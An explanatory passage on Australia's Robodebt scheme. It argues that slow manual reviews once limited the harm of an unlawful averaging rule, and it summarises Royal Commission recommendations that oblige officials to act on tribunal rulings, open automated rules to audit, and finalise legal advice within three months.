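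A few reviewers could have found Robodebt's flaw. At three hours each, officers could have checked a random sample of 59 debts from the 2015 pilots against payslips in about 180 hours. Even if only one debt in 20 had been wrong, the sample would very likely have included a wrong one, and the true share was probably far higher. The department launched the full system without properly evaluating the pilots.

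But the reading leaves out that the old officers asked employers for the missing detail. They therefore seldom needed to rely on an average, and when they did, the recipient had often agreed that it was accurate. They were also slow. At 20,000 reviews a year, the 1.15 million carried out under Robodebt would have taken 57 years. An unlawful rule would have harmed far fewer people at that speed, and tribunal rulings would have had time to catch up with it. The shortage of officers had limited the number of reviews, and the department removed that limit without replacing it.

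Adding reviewers at the end of the process would therefore have made little difference. Assigning an officer to each case or limiting the number of cases would have helped a lot, but neither would have been enough unless someone was also obliged to respond when the evidence showed that the rule was wrong.

Several recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) are meant to create that obligation. The agency should tell senior officials about tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues. The rules behind automated decisions should be open to independent experts, and a public body should have the power to audit them. A department that receives draft legal advice should finalise it within three months or record why it won't. The government accepted all of these recommendations, at least in principle.

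Under the three-month rule, the department would have had to finalise the draft advice of August 2018, or give written reasons for not doing so, by November of that year. The last version of Robodebt had started in October, and it went on to review 247,459 cases.
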